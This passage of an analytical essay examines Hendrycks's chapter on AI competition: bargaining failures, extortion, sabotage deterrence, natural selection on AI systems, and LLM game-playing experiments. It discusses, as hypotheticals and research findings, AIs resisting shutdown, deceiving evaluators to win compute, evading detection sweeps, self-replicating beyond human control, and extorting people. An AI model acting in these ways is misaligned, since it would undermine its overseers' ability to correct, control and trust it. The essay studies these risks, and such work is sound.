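Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often remove every bargain. Europe's leaders in 1914 believed strongly in striking first, yet they had lived in peace with the same weapons until that July. He thinks such advantages more likely narrow the range of possible bargains and make other problems harder to solve.

### Goods that nobody can divide

Rational parties may fail to reach a bargain when they can't usefully divide what they both want. Two friends who want the last jacket in a shop, for example, can't each take half. Hendrycks applies this to a hypothetical AI training system that would let its owner dominate the world. If several parties split its computing power, none of them would have a system that strong, so it may be rational to fight for the whole.

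Yet A and B could draw lots for the prize, with a 0.6 chance for A. They could then expect 0.6 and 0.4, compared with 0.50 and 0.25 from war. Or A could take the prize and pay B something between 0.25 and 0.50. Hendrycks writes that such payments work only if they are worth more than the good, but B needs only a payment worth more than it expects to get from fighting. His example of a successful payment is the $20 million that the United States paid Spain for the Philippines, but that payment came at the end of a war. Fearon mentions that President McKinley had explored buying Cuba to avoid that war.

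Powell concludes that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. The friends can toss a coin for the jacket because the loser will probably accept the result. The loser of a draw for a world-dominating AI would have no reason to trust the winner, who could take back any payment, so the loser might attack before the system was ready. Several parties could share an AI without splitting the hardware, by controlling it jointly or dividing what it produces, but they would face the same problem of trust.

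### What each side knows

Mistaken beliefs can also keep parties from reaching a bargain that would suit both. Suppose A correctly thinks it has a 0.6 chance of winning, but B thinks its own chance is 0.7. A demands at least 0.50 and B concedes at most 0.45, so they cannot agree. Hendrycks cites reports that Vladimir Putin underestimated Ukraine's willingness to fight in 2022.

Fearon argues that ignorance alone does not explain war, because the two sides could share what they know. They must also have a reason to mislead each other. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought the odds were even. Japan could not correct the Russians' mistake, because they had no reason to believe its claims and revealing details of its plans would have helped them.

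The same difficulty arises when one side doesn't know how much the other dreads war. Suppose A makes a single demand, and war would cost B either 0.15 or 0.35. B would certainly accept a demand of 0.75, but would accept 0.95 only at the higher cost. If A thinks the chance of the higher cost is above 56 percent, it does better to demand 0.95, knowingly risking a war. Asking B doesn't help, because B would claim the lower cost either way. When Russia warned Germany in July 1914 that it would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Costly threats, such as mobilising troops, are more convincing, but they can bring war closer.

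Hendrycks treats honest error and deliberate deception as separate factors and expects AI to worsen both. Language models state falsehoods, unreliable weapons may obscure what an enemy intends, and states may struggle to judge how strong a new model is. He also mentions Cicero, a Meta AI that plays the negotiation game Diplomacy and misleads other players. The difficulty of judging strength bears most directly on the bargaining model, but uncertainty does not necessarily make war more likely. It is dangerous when both sides overestimate their own chances. If instead A put its chances of winning at 0.5 and B put its own at 0.3, the range of bargains acceptable to both would run from 0.40 to 0.85, wider than before.

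He hopes that summits and a better understanding of AI risk will lead states to cooperate. That is plausible for shared dangers, which no state gains by hiding, but less plausible for states' own capabilities. Better information also doesn't always bring peace. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted.

Hendrycks also says that knowing these factors helps to predict AI-driven conflict. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that such conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular war breaks out depends on chance. The factors may therefore help identify where the risk is high, but not which dispute will end in war.

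### Inequality and divided governments

Hendrycks's discussion of inequality goes beyond bargaining theory. He cites research in which income inequality predicts violent crime, though some of his other evidence is about poverty or growth rather than inequality, such as the finding that people with incomes below $15,000 are three times as likely to be victims of violence as those above $75,000. He argues that conflict could continue even if AI made everyone rich, because people judge what they have by comparison with others. This is convincing for status, since not everyone can rank first, but less so when he infers from Say's law, the idea that production creates demand, that abundance reliably turns back into scarcity. He also suggests that AIs may feel social envy, but his evidence concerns people, and his argument that selection favours the dissatisfied applies to AIs only if selection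 acts on them.

In the bargaining model, inequality alone doesn't cause war. If A would win with probability 0.9, it would get at least 0.80 of the territory, and B would still do better to accept the rest than to fight. The risk of war arises when shares don't match strength, for example if A held only 0.3 of the territory but could expect 0.50 from war.

Like the model of arms spending, this one treats each side as a single decision-maker, and Hendrycks assumes the same of AI agents. Powell shows what can happen without that assumption. Suppose a state has a 0.6 chance of winning a war that destroys a fifth of the prize. The state as a whole should accept any share above 0.48, and its rival would concede up to 0.68. But suppose its ruling faction takes 90 percent of the state's share while in power and 10 percent after losing power. If the faction has an even chance of staying in power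 after a deal but a 90 percent chance after a victory, it needs a share of about 0.79. That is more than the rival would concede, so the faction chooses a war that leaves the country worse off.

### Extortion

Hendrycks discusses extortion as part of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson described strategies that give a player more than its partner while making cooperation the partner's best reply. One of these, Extort-2, cooperates with a probability that depends on the previous round. Suppose two cooperators score 3 each, two defectors score 1 each, and a lone defector scores 5 while its partner scores 0. Extort-2 then cooperates with probability 8/9 after mutual cooperation, 1/3 after exploiting a cooperator, 1/2 after its partner exploits it, and 0 after mutual defection.

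Against a partner who always cooperates, the extortion strategy ends up cooperating three-quarters of the time. It averages 3.5 points per round, and the partner averages 2.25. A partner who always defected would average only 1, so the partner does better by giving in.

Hendrycks finds these results extremely worrying for a world with a few powerful AIs, though he acknowledges that the models rest on fragile assumptions. The victim is in a better position than the scores suggest, because if it refuses to cooperate until the terms improve, it loses 1.25 a round while the extortionist loses 2.5. Two players using Extort-2 also end up defecting against each other permanently.

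Ransom and blackmail work through threats, like those of the ruthless AI. Both sides usually prefer payment to the threat being carried out, so there is a bargaining range too. Hendrycks expects extortionists to carry out more threats if they misjudge what their targets will pay.

His most extreme case is an AI that simulates vast numbers of sentient minds and threatens to torture them. He considers it improbable but potentially worse than anything in history. Giving other AIs good values might even make them easier to extort. An AI that counted every victim equally would respond to the difference between a thousand victims and a million, which people hardly feel, and an impartial AI would care about strangers.

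This follows if the target weighs each threat separately. A target that looks ahead might refuse. If giving up 2 now would bring 60 more demands of the same size, it would do better to refuse once and lose 100. Hendrycks fears that such refusals would lead to more executed threats. They might at first, but once extortionists know that a target never gives in, they have little reason to threaten it. The scenario also requires that software can suffer, which nobody knows, and that the extortionist can prove it has such minds, since otherwise it could be bluffing.

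He also imagines an AI that releases a slow-acting pathogen and offers the cure in return for obedience. This scenario doesn't depend on software being sentient. As with blackmail, the protection is to limit what the AI can get hold of.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

In March 2025, Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. They propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state that tries to dominate through AI should expect rivals to sabotage its project, by cyberattack or even strikes on its data centres. The proposal relies on the logic of preventive war, since rivals would act before power shifted to a leader they could not trust to use it gently. Sabotage destroys far less than war, which makes the threat more believable. If *d* were 0.05,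 Powell's condition would justify a strike over a shift of little more than 0.05, although the comparison is rough because sabotage may only delay a project. The limited destruction is also a danger, because states might attack projects that threatened only a modest shift, and might do so with poor information about a rival's progress.

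## Does natural selection act on AI systems?

Game theory and bargaining theory study what a given set of players will do. In the last part of Chapter 7, Hendrycks asks which players will be left after many rounds of competition. He claims that natural selection probably acts on AI systems and that by default it will make them selfish. The first claim is fairly easy to defend because the conditions for natural selection are undemanding, but the second needs further assumptions about who decides which AIs to copy.

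### Evolution without genes

Generalized Darwinism is the idea that natural selection can explain change outside biology. One of Hendrycks's examples is an 18th-century French tune, "Ah! Vous dirai-je, Maman". Mozart wrote his own version, English speakers later set the poem "The Star" to it, and children now know it as "Twinkle Twinkle", "The Alphabet Song" or "Baa Baa Black Sheep". Most tunes of that time have no such later versions because fewer people liked them enough to pass them on.

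Something can spread without being good for anyone. When websites imitate the headlines that attract the most clicks, headlines become more sensational, whether or not readers learn more from them. Fitness in this sense measures only how many successors something leaves. Hendrycks gives the example of sea sponges, which are neither quick nor clever but have outlasted many animals that are.

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions. Individuals must differ (variation), later individuals must resemble the ones they come from (retention), and some variants must leave more successors than others (differential fitness). Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet all three.

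For variation, he points out that people build many AIs for different jobs, and that the leading system's profits attract challengers. Groups of different models also often predict better than any single one, which gives developers a reason to keep several. *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) argues instead that models pursuing the same goal with the same data converge, so developers would have to add heritable variation through deliberate mutation. But Lewontin's conditions don't depend on where variation comes from, and engineers supply some when they try ten training recipes. Still, if every developer copies the same recipe, selection has fewer differences to act on.

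As evidence of retention, Hendrycks notes that developers adapt older models, imitate their rivals' features, and reuse architectures and datasets, and that AIs produce training data for later AIs. He requires only some similarity between generations and calls this a very easy standard to meet, but it may be too easy. In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), a reply to Hendrycks's earlier paper on the subject, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich quote Lewontin's original version, in which parents and offspring must resemble each other in how many successors they leave. A new model could share its predecessor's architecture but lack the quirk that made the predecessor popular, in which case the predecessor's success would not spread the quirk.

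Retention can also produce change without selection. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, found that a simple model of a learner trained on its parent's output exactly reproduces the Wright-Fisher process, a standard model in population genetics in which each generation draws its traits at random from the one before. If 10 of a model's 100 outputs contain an odd phrase, its successor may produce 12 such outputs or 7. After enough generations the phrase will be in every output or in none, and it has a 10 percent chance of being in every output although nobody prefers it. A trait can therefore spread through a line of models without helping them. Gilestro also found that verified real data works like immigration, and that its effect depends on the absolute number of real samples, not their share.

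Differential fitness is the most obvious condition, since people use and copy some AIs more than others. Hendrycks lists traits that might help an AI spread, such as being safe or merely seeming safe. An AI that is easy to switch off may do worse than one that has become part of critical infrastructure.

*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same case more formally. Its population consists of whole trained models and their lines of descent, which developers copy, modify, deploy or abandon. The small adjustments a model undergoes during training count as development, like an animal's growth, rather than selection. So an AI that becomes more cautious during training has not evolved in this sense, but a population of AIs evolves if developers keep the cautious models and drop the others.

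Hendrycks also applies evolution to AI developers. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and adopted a capped-profit structure in 2019, and some of its safety-minded staff left to found Anthropic, which later became commercial too. He sees this as selection against ideas about safety, but grants that no selection events took place. Researchers changed their conduct because they expected to fall behind otherwise, and the race models explain that foresight without evolution.

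### What the Price equation tells you

In the 1970s the population geneticist George Price derived an equation that splits the change in a trait from one generation to the next into two parts:

Δz̄ = Cov(ω, z) + Eω(Δz)

- z is an individual's score for some trait, and z̄ is the average score in the population.
- Δz̄ is the change in that average between the parents' generation and their successors'.
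- ω is relative fitness, the number of successors an individual leaves divided by the average number.
- Cov(ω, z) is the covariance of fitness and the trait. To find it, multiply each individual's distance from the average fitness by its distance from the average score, then average the results. It is positive if high scorers tend to leave more successors.
- Eω(Δz) is the average difference between a successor and its parent, counting parents with more successors more heavily.

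Suppose a company has three variants of an AI agent and scores each from 0 to 1 for autonomy, meaning how much it does without asking a person.

| Variant | Autonomy (z) | Successors | Relative fitness (ω) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 0.8 | 3 | 1.5 |

The average autonomy is 0.5. For A, the two distances are −0.5 and −0.3, which multiply to 0.15. The product is 0 for B and 0.15 for C. The three products average 0.1, so if every successor is an exact copy, the average autonomy rises to 0.6. Counting the successors directly also gives 0.6, since the six have a total score of 3.6.

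Suppose the developers retrain every successor so that it scores 0.1 lower than its parent. The covariance is still 0.1, but the second term is −0.1, so the average stays at 0.5. Selection for autonomy is as strong as before, but the retraining cancels its effect on the average.

Hendrycks writes that the equation lets us predict what happens when Lewontin's conditions apply, but we can do so only if we already know how many successors each variant will leave and how those successors will differ from their parents. If customers distrusted autonomous agents, A might leave three successors and C only one. The covariance would be −0.1, average autonomy would fall to 0.4, and the equation would still hold. Hendrycks acknowledges that the equation does not explain why a trait goes with having more successors, and any forecast depends on the reason. Perhaps the developers never considered autonomy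 and copied C because it wrote the best code. If they later find a less autonomous model that codes equally well, the trend toward autonomy may stop.

Selection cannot continue without new variants, so even a steady preference has limited effects if none appear. If exact copies of A, B and C again leave one, two and three successors each, the average rises from 0.6 to only about 0.67, because half of the population already descends from C and a sixth from A. The average can never pass 0.8. If the developers also subtract 0.1 each round, the average after two rounds is about 0.47, lower than at the start.

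*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) distinguishes three ways AI systems could acquire new traits. In Darwinian evolution, developers select among existing models or agents. In Lamarckian evolution, models inherit improvements that earlier ones learned. In agent-directed evolution, the agent decides where to search for improvements. The covariance term captures the Darwinian part. The other two mostly affect the difference between parent and successor, which is probably the larger term when a company spends months designing a new model rather than selecting among existing ones.

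Hendrycks also cites Fisher's fundamental theorem, by which a more varied population adapts faster. The theorem follows from the Price equation if the trait is fitness and successors are exact copies. The average number of successors then rises by its variance divided by its mean, in this case by 0.67/2, from 2 to about 2.33. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, warns that the rise is guaranteed only when copying is nearly perfect. A variant that leaves 10 successors, half of which work, loses in the long run to one that leaves 8, three-quarters of which work. AIs that redesign their successors from scratch would be very far from copying themselves perfectly.

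### Conflict inside a system

Natural selection can act on parts of a thing as well as on the whole, and it can favor traits that help a part but harm the whole. Hendrycks's example is mitochondria, structures in cells that have their own DNA. Offspring inherit them only from their mothers. Suppose a normal mother has two daughters and two sons, and a mutation in her mitochondria would give her three daughters and no sons. She would then have three offspring instead of four, but three daughters instead of two could pass on her mitochondria. The mutation would spread even though it harmed the animals that carried it.

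Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* made this "gene's eye view" famous, and Hendrycks extends it to an "information's eye view" that covers any information that people, animals or machines copy. He calls the clash between a system's parts intrasystem goal conflict, and thinks it could occur in AI systems even when people have specified the systems' goals correctly. For instance, an agent might give parts of its task to sub-agents, and these might replace the original goal with their own, which he compares to a coup.

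The coup and the mitochondria work differently, however. Mitochondria come into conflict with the rest of the animal because they have their own route into the next generation, but a sub-agent can subvert a task without having any successors. Such a sub-agent is more like the ruling faction that chose a war that would harm its country. The quarrels at OpenAI that Hendrycks cites, including the board's attempt to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, are also like this. These problems are real, but they come from delegating work to someone with other aims, which does not require evolution.

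An evolutionary version would need something that spreads between AI systems separately from the systems. Suppose a company's agents write notes in a shared memory, and one note contains an instruction to copy it into every new file. The note would multiply even if it slowed the agents down. Checking each sub-agent's work might catch a coup, but stopping the note would require controlling what agents can copy into the memory.

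### What "selfish" means

Hendrycks defines selfishness as furthering the propagation of one's own information at the expense of others, and he stresses that it involves no malice. For example, the lancet liver fluke, a parasite, has no wish to hurt the ant whose brain it takes over. It makes the ant climb a stalk of grass, where a sheep eats both of them and the fluke continues its life cycle. Selfishness in this sense can also include cooperation. Hendrycks gives the example of some chains of bacteria, in which about one cell in ten kills itself to provide nitrogen for the rest. The other cells are its clones, so its death ultimately serves its own information.

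Even suicide can help spread a cell's information, so it is unsurprising that natural selection produces traits that spread information. Whatever the traits are, they are the ones that left the most successors. The claim becomes informative, and worrying, only with the words "at the expense of others". A guide dog also helps spread its genes by being useful, since breeders want more dogs like it. To expect AIs that harm people, we need a reason to think that harming people is a good way for an AI to leave successors.

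Hendrycks's examples of selfish AI are mostly about effects that don't require a motive. An AI might put people out of work just by being efficient, or plead not to be shut down because models that plead survive longer. Elsewhere in the chapter he turns to motives, suggesting that AIs may feel social envy and that "selfish, power-seeking AIs" may come to control most of humanity's resources. The two kinds of selfishness call for different precautions. Unemployment is a matter for economic policy even if every AI is harmless in itself, while an AI that wants power may work against whatever people do to limit it.

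Boudry and Friederich think the argument depends on confusing selfish genes with selfish individuals. Dawkins emphasised that selfish genes can produce altruistic animals. One could say a cocker spaniel's genes manipulate breeders by giving the dog floppy ears, but this adds nothing to the simpler explanation that people like floppy ears, and it doesn't make the dog selfish.

Hendrycks argues that natural selection favors selfishness mainly through an example of foxes that share their food. When food is scarce, one fox steals from the common store and raises more cubs than the rest. Her cubs inherit the habit, and after several generations most foxes steal. He concludes that altruism that lowers an individual's own fitness is unstable, except in special cases such as helping relatives, and that harsher competition makes selfishness spread faster.

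The story has no keeper who controls which foxes reproduce. Suppose that in a lean year a fox that shares leaves two surviving cubs and a thief leaves three, so thieves spread. If a keeper removes the whole litter of every thief he catches, and catches more than one in three, thieves leave fewer than two cubs on average. Sharing then spreads instead, even though the foxes are as hungry as before. Which behavior spreads depends on who controls the foxes' reproduction and how much theft he notices.

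### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich base their main objection on this point. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but argue that this tells us little because evolution can be more or less Darwinian. Here they follow the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who compared evolving populations along several dimensions. Typical Darwinian evolution works through small, undirected changes that pass from parent to offspring, whereas AI developers borrow ideas from one another, make large changes at once and choose what to keep with a purpose in mind.

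Boudry and Friederich compare AI to domesticated animals, whose breeders decide which ones reproduce. Breeders have made many kinds of dogs meek and obedient, partly by killing the aggressive ones. A dog that behaved selfishly towards its owner would have had few descendants. Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions as fully as wolves do, but the results are nearly opposite. Boudry and Friederich conclude that Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it acts on AI, then predicts the results as if he had shown that blind selection acts on it. In an appendix to *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, he set aside the difference between natural and artificial selection on the grounds that it matters little to biological theory. They reply that it matters a great deal for predicting which traits will spread.

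This is a good objection to the claim that AIs will become selfish by default. But as Boudry and Friederich say, it doesn't show that AIs will be safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army might breed AIs to kill. Domestication produces the traits that breeders select for, which may not be the ones everyone else wants.

The two sides are closer than they first appear, because one of Hendrycks's remedies, selecting against the most harmful AIs and for those that faithfully assist people, is a form of domestication. They disagree about whether competing companies will do this without outside pressure. Boudry and Friederich cite aviation and nuclear energy, which became safer although companies and states competed in both. Pan Am went bankrupt partly because of the security failures revealed by the Lockerbie bombing of 1988.

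But regulators oversaw both industries, as Boudry and Friederich acknowledge, so the cases support safety rules at least as much as they support markets. Passengers could also see which airlines had accidents, and they had an obvious interest in avoiding those airlines. Customers have less reason to avoid an AI whose harm falls on other people.

### Many breeders

The best reply to the domestication objection is that AI has no single breeder. *Evolvable AI* (2026), by the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. The paper cites models that anyone can download, modify and copy, and whose users, hobbyists and competitors all influence what spreads. Müller and his colleagues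 write that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology" (quoted in Boudry, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*). A company might select for docility, and a platform that used its model might then select for engagement or the ability to evade filters.

Boudry answers that selection by many people still counts as breeding. Thousands of people produced medieval crops and dog breeds without a central plan, and their varied tastes led to different kinds of dogs. He thinks that varied selectors make AIs less likely to all converge on one type, selfish or otherwise. If a platform breeds an AI to be addictive, the harm comes from people who want profits, as with cigarettes.

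He is right that selection by a crowd of people isn't the same as blind selection. But people's preferences cancel out only where they differ. Suppose one customer wants an AI for accounting, another for tutoring and a third for customer service. All three will keep a system longer if it is expensive to replace, even though none of them chose it for that trait. Darwin called a related process "unconscious selection", in which people change a breed by favouring some animals without intending the change. Hendrycks's worry about AIs that become hard to switch off fits this process well, and it doesn't depend on selection being blind or on AIs having a drive to survive.

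The example of the foxes and their keeper shows how uneven standards among developers can matter. Suppose an AI with an unwanted trait leaves three successors if nobody catches it, and an ordinary AI leaves two. Half of all copying happens at careful developers, which catch and discard half of the AIs with the trait, and the other half happens at developers that catch none. If models pass freely between the two groups, an AI with the trait leaves 2.25 successors on average, so the trait spreads even though half the industry selects against it. The careful developers could still keep it from spreading on their own if they caught more than two-thirds of the AIs with the trait.

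If the developers don't share their models, the trait dies out among the careful developers' AIs and takes over among the careless developers' AIs. After that, the careless developers' AIs triple every generation while the careful developers' only double. Starting from equal numbers, the careless developers would have 88 percent of all AIs after five generations. This result depends on the assumptions that the trait never puts customers off and that nobody punishes the careless developers. Hendrycks's argument is therefore stronger as a claim about uneven standards among competing developers than as a claim about natural selection in general.

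Müller and his colleagues also think that breeding AI differs from breeding cattle in what people select for. Farmers changed the taste of milk or the size of corn, which didn't affect their control over the cow or the plant. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which could close the gap in ability that lets people stay in control. Boudry replies that chess computers have become far better than any grandmaster but no harder to control. This shows that ability at a task does not by itself create a wish to escape. But a chess program can only choose moves, whereas an agent with access to email and computer code can cause trouble in many more ways, whatever its goals.

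### When the breeder can be fooled

People can select against a harmful trait only if they can tell which individuals have it. Harris models what happens when AIs design their own successors and people decide how much computing power each AI gets. That allocation is the AI's fitness. Each program can lead to new programs but never back to an old one, so the population moves along a branching tree. Fitness may not rise, because a line of AIs could keep designing worse successors. But if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has a fixed minimum chance of starting a line of descendants just like itself, the population approaches the highest fitness it can reach, because a line that finds a good design can keep it.

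However, people may want something other than what they reward. Suppose an AI's share of computing power depends on how useful it is plus how much it deceives its evaluators. An AI with usefulness 6 and no deception gets 6 units, while one with usefulness 5 and deception 2 gets 7. Harris shows that evolution under such a rule increases both usefulness and deception. He suggests allocating computing power by performance on well-defined tasks, which would give the deceptive AI only 5 units. This works only for tasks with a clear right answer, and much of what people want from AI, such as sound advice, doesn't have one. The model also leaves out communication between AIs and doesn't let them adapt to people's behavior.

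The result helps with a difficulty that Boudry and Friederich raise. They consider an AI that understands how people select it and hides its selfish aims until it can safely act on them, but object that such an AI must already be selfish, so the argument is circular. Harris's AIs have no aims to hide, but a program that happens to look better than it is still gets more computing power and more successors, just as an edible fly that looks like a wasp may escape the birds.

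Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that current AIs lack even this kind of interest. A gene benefits from deception because its future numbers depend on the outcome, but a deployed language model gains nothing when it misleads someone. In his view, a model that seems to deceive is imitating the people who wrote its training text. That seems right for a single conversation with a model that no longer changes. It is less clear when a company uses customers' ratings to decide which version to keep or how to train the next one, because an answer that wins a high rating by misleading the customer then influences which models come later.

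Developers retrain models when they find deception, and Boudry takes this as evidence that domestication works. This resembles the Price equation example, in which developers took 0.1 off every successor's autonomy. They could do so because they had a score for autonomy itself. If they could measure only how autonomous an agent seemed during tests, retraining might lower that score without changing how the agent behaves elsewhere.

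Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that people will have to judge complex AIs by their behavior, because they won't understand their inner workings, and that tests of behavior can miss rare catastrophic failures. Boudry answers that dog breeders knew nothing of genetics and managed well enough. But a breeder watches each dog for years, and one bad dog can do only limited harm. If an AI fails disastrously once in 10,000 tasks, 1,000 tests have less than a 10 percent chance of revealing a failure. Over a million tasks for customers, it would fail about 100 times.

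### Copies without a breeder

Boudry, Friederich and Müller's group agree that AIs that reproduced without human control would be dangerous. Tierra is a digital environment in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites appeared there, then parasites of those parasites, although nobody had given the programs a goal. The programs stayed in a closed environment, but they show that blind selection can produce exploitation in software.

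Müller and his colleagues argue that some methods of developing AI are moving closer to such an ecosystem. Their leading example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which takes a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version and tests it. New versions can also become better at improving the code of later ones. Boudry points out that the tests are mostly programming problems that people chose, so people still decide which agents have successors. On his description, the machine is a breeding program that needs little human work. It would no longer be one if agents could choose their own tests or keep copies running after failing them.

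There is some evidence that AIs can copy themselves. In their reply, Müller and his colleagues cite a 2025 paper that reports self-replication without explicit prompting, and a 2026 paper in which models broke into other computers and copied themselves there. They acknowledge that neither is yet a result of evolution. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses copy themselves without any source of variation. Natural selection needs variation, so it could act on escaped AIs only if they changed and passed the changes on. An AI that edits its own instructions before copying them might meet this condition quite easily.

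Trying to remove such AIs could then make the problem worse. Suppose 10,000 copies are at large and ten of them have a change that hides them from a detection program. If a sweep removes all the others, every later copy will descend from those ten. Müller's group compares this to antibiotics, which promote resistance when they don't kill all the bacteria.

Boudry accepts the comparison and expects some AIs to escape eventually. He doesn't expect a catastrophe, because defenders have kept up with computer viruses for decades and parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. The comparison with parasites is less reassuring than it seems. A parasite that kills all its hosts usually dies too, which limits the harm, but feral AIs would need people only for as long as their computers and electricity supply required human maintenance.

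Both sides favour prevention. Boudry endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Müller and his colleagues go further and want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and complete, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the Hungarian institute where Szathmáry works. Such control would be hard to reconcile with models that anyone may download, since their developers no longer decide who copies or changes them.

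Regulators would also need to know when a system has started to evolve. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that the distinction between breeders and ecosystems will be hard to apply without measurable thresholds, and propose a risk assessment that looks at the whole system of agents instead of one model's abilities. Based on Lewontin's conditions, an assessor could measure how much copies differ, whether their changes pass to later copies, and whether the changes affect how many copies survive. To tell a breeder from an ecosystem, the assessor would also have to check whether any copy can keep running or make more copies without a person's approval.

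## Do AI agents behave as these models predict?

Hendrycks argues mostly from theory, but researchers can check whether AI agents play games as Chapter 7 assumes. Some have had language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play the Prisoner's Dilemma, share fisheries, set prices and lead imaginary countries.

These experiments test whether language models behave like Hendrycks's rational, self-interested players when a prompt gives them the rules and a goal, so they cannot refute the mathematics.

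### Repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas

One of Hendrycks's predictions is easy to test. He writes that AIs that interact repeatedly may cooperate, but only if they are unsure enough about when their interactions will end.

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and two older OpenAI models play games with a known end, lasting ten rounds, against one another and against simple programs. Two cooperators scored 8 points each per round and two defectors 5 each, while a lone defector scored 10 and its partner nothing. One program defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again, and earned 90 points over those nine rounds instead of the 72 it would have earned by cooperating.

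GPT-4's play fits the prediction but is weak evidence for the reasoning behind the prediction. GPT-4 was playing against a program that always cooperates, and defection is the best reply to such a player however long the game lasts. GPT-4 also began to cooperate again after the researchers mentioned that the other player sometimes made mistakes, even though the payoffs and the length of the game had not changed.

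Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, varied the chance that a match would end. Each main tournament began with 24 players: two copies each of ten standard strategies, such as tit-for-tat, and of two language models, one from Google and one from OpenAI. In each of five phases, every player met every other, and then strategies with above-average scores tended to gain copies while the rest tended to lose them.

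Their payoffs were the same as in the Extort-2 example. With these payoffs, the threat of permanent defection can sustain cooperation in the repeated game if the chance of another round is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or one in two. The table shows how often the newer pair of models cooperated.

| Chance that the match ends after each round | Can the threat sustain cooperation? | Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash | OpenAI's GPT-4o mini |
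|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Yes | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | Yes | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | No | 2% | 96% |

Gemini behaved much as Hendrycks would predict. GPT-4o mini did the opposite, cooperating most when it had the least reason to. In the tournament with the 75 percent chance of ending, this led to its elimination by the third phase, while Gemini went from 2 copies to 16. GPT-4o mini's behavior contradicts Hendrycks's prediction, but its elimination supports his broader point that competition can remove cooperative agents. With a 10 percent chance of ending, however, GPT-4o mini grew from 2 copies to 3 while Gemini stayed at 2.

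Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so a difference of one copy means little. They also chose the rule for copying strategies, so the selection was artificial, as in breeding. Their ten standard strategies do not include Extort-2 or anything like it, so the tournaments do not test Hendrycks's worry about extortion.

The models differed more in style than in score. In a final tournament, small models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic played one another, a program that guesses its opponent's strategy, and a player that chose at random. All three models cooperated more than 90 percent of the time. But in the round after a partner exploited them, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku cooperated 63 percent of the time, GPT-4o mini 47 percent and Gemini only 9 percent. *Not a Monolith* (2026) likewise reports that models from different Chinese laboratories settle into different patterns of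 cooperation. The company that trains a model has a large influence on how it plays, so predictions about "AI agents" in general may be too coarse.

### The same payoffs in other words

A model trained on text about the Prisoner's Dilemma may recognise the game and give the textbook answer. Its play would then match game theory's predictions partly because its training text included game theory.

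Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the random endings made memorised answers of little use. The endings did make it harder to recall a winning strategy, but a model could still recognise the game and apply the theory to the new numbers. Gemini seems to have done this in one written explanation, which named the Prisoner's Dilemma and described tit-for-tat in the usual terms, as "nice", "retaliatory" and "forgiving". The explanation also gave the expected length of the match as four rounds. The correct average is one and a third, because the match had a 75 percent chance of ending after each round. Gemini then cooperated, which it hardly ever did in that tournament. Payne and Alloui-Cros take the mistake as a sign that the written reasoning affected the choice.

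Some researchers try to prevent models from recognising the game. Akata and colleagues labelled the options with arbitrary letters and changed their order, the units and the cover story. GPT-4 remained unforgiving in nearly all of these versions. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) uses prompts that omit the game's name and any mention of prison. Neither approach hides the payoffs, and a model may recognise the game from those alone.

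*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a benchmark that presents AI safety problems as games, suggests that stating the payoffs makes models more likely to choose the equilibrium. It tested 14 models on realistic scenarios with and without explicit payoffs. Adding the numbers raised the share of equilibrium choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken by 7.7 percentage points and lowered the share of choices that were best for the whole group by 10.6. In 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas that gave only the payoffs and no story, the vast majority of models defected.

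The story around a game also affects cooperation. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) compares two settings for the same payoffs, a business deal and friends sharing something. The friendly setting raised cooperation by about 31 percentage points across three models and four games, after a 30 percent reduction for caution. This estimate is rough because it uses rates reconstructed from earlier publications, not new experiments. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) examines instructions that moralise or stress risk, and different ways of presenting the history of play.

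These results make the book's models less useful for forecasting how AI agents will behave, though they do not refute the models' logic. In Hendrycks's models, the payoffs determine what a rational agent does, however the situation is described. A language model has no stake in the points, and it responds to the whole prompt. The experiments also suggest that language models behave most like Hendrycks's agents when their task looks like a game theory exercise. An AI agent that negotiates a delivery contract rarely sees a payoff table, so its behavior may depend more on how its user describes the job.

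Language models can also behave like people rather than rational players. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) reports that suitably calibrated models reproduce the average behavior of human participants in cooperation games. A model that imitates people will cooperate more than a purely self-interested player would.

### Coordination and shared resources

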